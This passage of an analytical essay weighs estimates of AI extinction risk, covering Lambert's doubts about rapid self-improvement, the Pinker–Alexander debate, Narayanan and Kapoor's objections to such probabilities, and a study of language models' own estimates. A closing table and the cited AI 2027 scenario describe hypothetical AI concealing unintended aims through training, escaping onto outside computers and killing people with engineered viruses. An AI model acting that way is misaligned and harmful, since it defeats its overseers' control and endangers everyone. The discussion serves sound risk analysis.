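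This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by an AI that plans carefully and wants to survive. It doesn't apply to a person who uses AI to make a virus, and the essay also says that misuse could cause massive death. An AI with a badly chosen goal might also destroy what it depends on, as people sometimes do. Checkpoints help only if people stop at them, which is harder when every company fears that its rivals won't stop.

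In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that AI will improve itself as quickly as believers in an intelligence explosion expect. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI but each round yields much less than they predict. He argues that models are superhuman at mathematics and some programming but weak at intuition and creativity, and that people still have to decide how to use a company's limited computers. He adds that researchers have not shown that self-improvement would lead to the disasters they predict.

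If he is right, people will have longer to study each generation of models, and the risk over the next decade is lower than Hubinger thinks. Slower progress would not by itself solve the alignment problem. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to improve itself. Lambert himself thinks biological risks and attacks on infrastructure are worth debating, but that extinction is not.

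### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker questions what people mean by superintelligence. After Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate in September 2026, Pinker declined but set out four arguments in an open letter. In the first, he objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing AI. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

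Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass humans. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted such progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. One example from 2022 was a model that couldn't add one trophy to two others. GPT-4 could, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training, so it makes sense to speak of general ability.

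Alexander is more convincing than Pinker about progress, but Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. However clever an AI is, it can't work out how a new virus will spread through a city just by thinking. It would need tests, which take time and may attract attention, and this could delay an attack or make it fail. But an AI wouldn't need to know everything to kill most people, just as physicists didn't need to know everything to build the atomic bomb.

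Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker also cited Alexander's estimates that AI has a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. He noted that the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year when they published, though their median dates were later. If the year passes without anything like the scenario, that will be some evidence against their timing, but little evidence about whether a later superintelligence would be dangerous.

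### Can anyone put a number on it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all of these estimates, high and low. In a 2024 essay, they argued that a probability needs a basis, and that there are only a few kinds. An insurer can use past cases to estimate how many houses will burn down. An astronomer can use the theory of gravity to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Without past cases or a theory, we can rely on people who have judged similar questions well. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, no accepted theory of it, and no forecasters with a relevant record.

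The last gap is hard to fill because good results on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters. Even if she is exactly right about all of them, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none will happen. Her record would then look no better than that of someone who gave each disaster one chance in a million. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events, and Lambert calls estimating annihilation "useless".

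The main reply is that people have to decide what to do anyway, and their decisions depend on how likely they think the danger is. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and does nothing is acting as though the risk is too small to matter.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, but would slow medical research so much that 10 million people die who would otherwise have lived. The rule saves lives on balance if the chance of extinction is above 0.25%. The tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) could both support it. If the rule cost 100 million lives, the chance would have to be above 2.5%, and the two groups should disagree. (The rule and its costs are invented.)

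Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, including very low ones. That is good advice where such policies exist, and the tournament suggests that some do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, despite their very different forecasts. But some choices, such as halting the training of new models for several years, would be sensible if the risk were 10% but foolish if it were one in a million. For those choices, someone has to judge which estimates are more credible.

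### Agreement from a shared source

The number of people who share an estimate is a poor guide to its credibility if they all got it from the same source. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and believes researchers are twice as likely to worry if a catastrophe is coming as they are if it isn't. Learning that one researcher is worried should raise the person's estimate to about 2%. Learning that five are worried should raise it to about 24% if each studied the question separately, because each doubles the odds. If four of them simply trusted the fifth, the estimate should rise only to about 2%.

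Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of the ESPAI's questions about extinction or disempowerment, five times each. The average answer was 10.2%, and nine in ten models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers to the same question from 1,321 researchers varied far more, with nine in ten between 0% and 70%.

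The models agree with one another more than the researchers do, but this doesn't show that they know more, because developers train them on much of the same text, including news reports about the ESPAI and Hinton's 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models to respond.

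Some results are harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher numbers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The higher numbers may reflect some insight into what AI can do, or just different parts of the training data. Newer models agreed with each other more closely but didn't give higher estimates. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates and asking them again, since an answer of 10% would then be more interesting.

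Researchers are far more independent than this, as the wide spread of their answers shows. But they too read the same papers and listen to the same famous people, so a thousand signatures on an open letter provide much less than a thousand times the evidence of one.

### What should change the estimate

A careful person should give most weight to evidence about the separate steps that lead to mass death. For the route through loss of control, these might include:

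| Step | Evidence that would raise the estimate | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people at research | Each generation of models speeds up work on the next by more than the one before | Gains shrink as experiments, chips or human decisions hold up the work |
| It pursues aims that its developers didn't intend | Models keep such aims hidden through training meant to remove them | Researchers can reliably detect a model's aims and correct them |
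| People fail to stop it | A model survives for weeks on outside computers while experts try to remove it | Developers catch and stop every escape in realistic tests |
| Most people die | Studies show that defences would fail against a virus designed by AI | Vaccines, clean air and checks on DNA orders would contain such a virus |

Suppose someone gives these four steps probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 5%. If new experiments convinced them that the second step was 80% likely, their estimate would double to 10%. But their estimate should hardly change if a hundred more researchers said they were worried because of experiments that everyone had already read about.

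Endorsements can still matter when they bring new information. A sceptic who changes his mind after seeing a particular result gives others a reason to look at that result. An employee who has worked with unreleased models may have seen behaviour that outsiders haven't, so it is reasonable to take her more seriously. But unless her company publishes the evidence, outsiders can't tell how much of her worry comes from what she saw and how much from the people she works with. Lambert thinks the employee's fear of extinction is misplaced but also wants the labs to be more open about what their models do, so that more scientists can study the problem.
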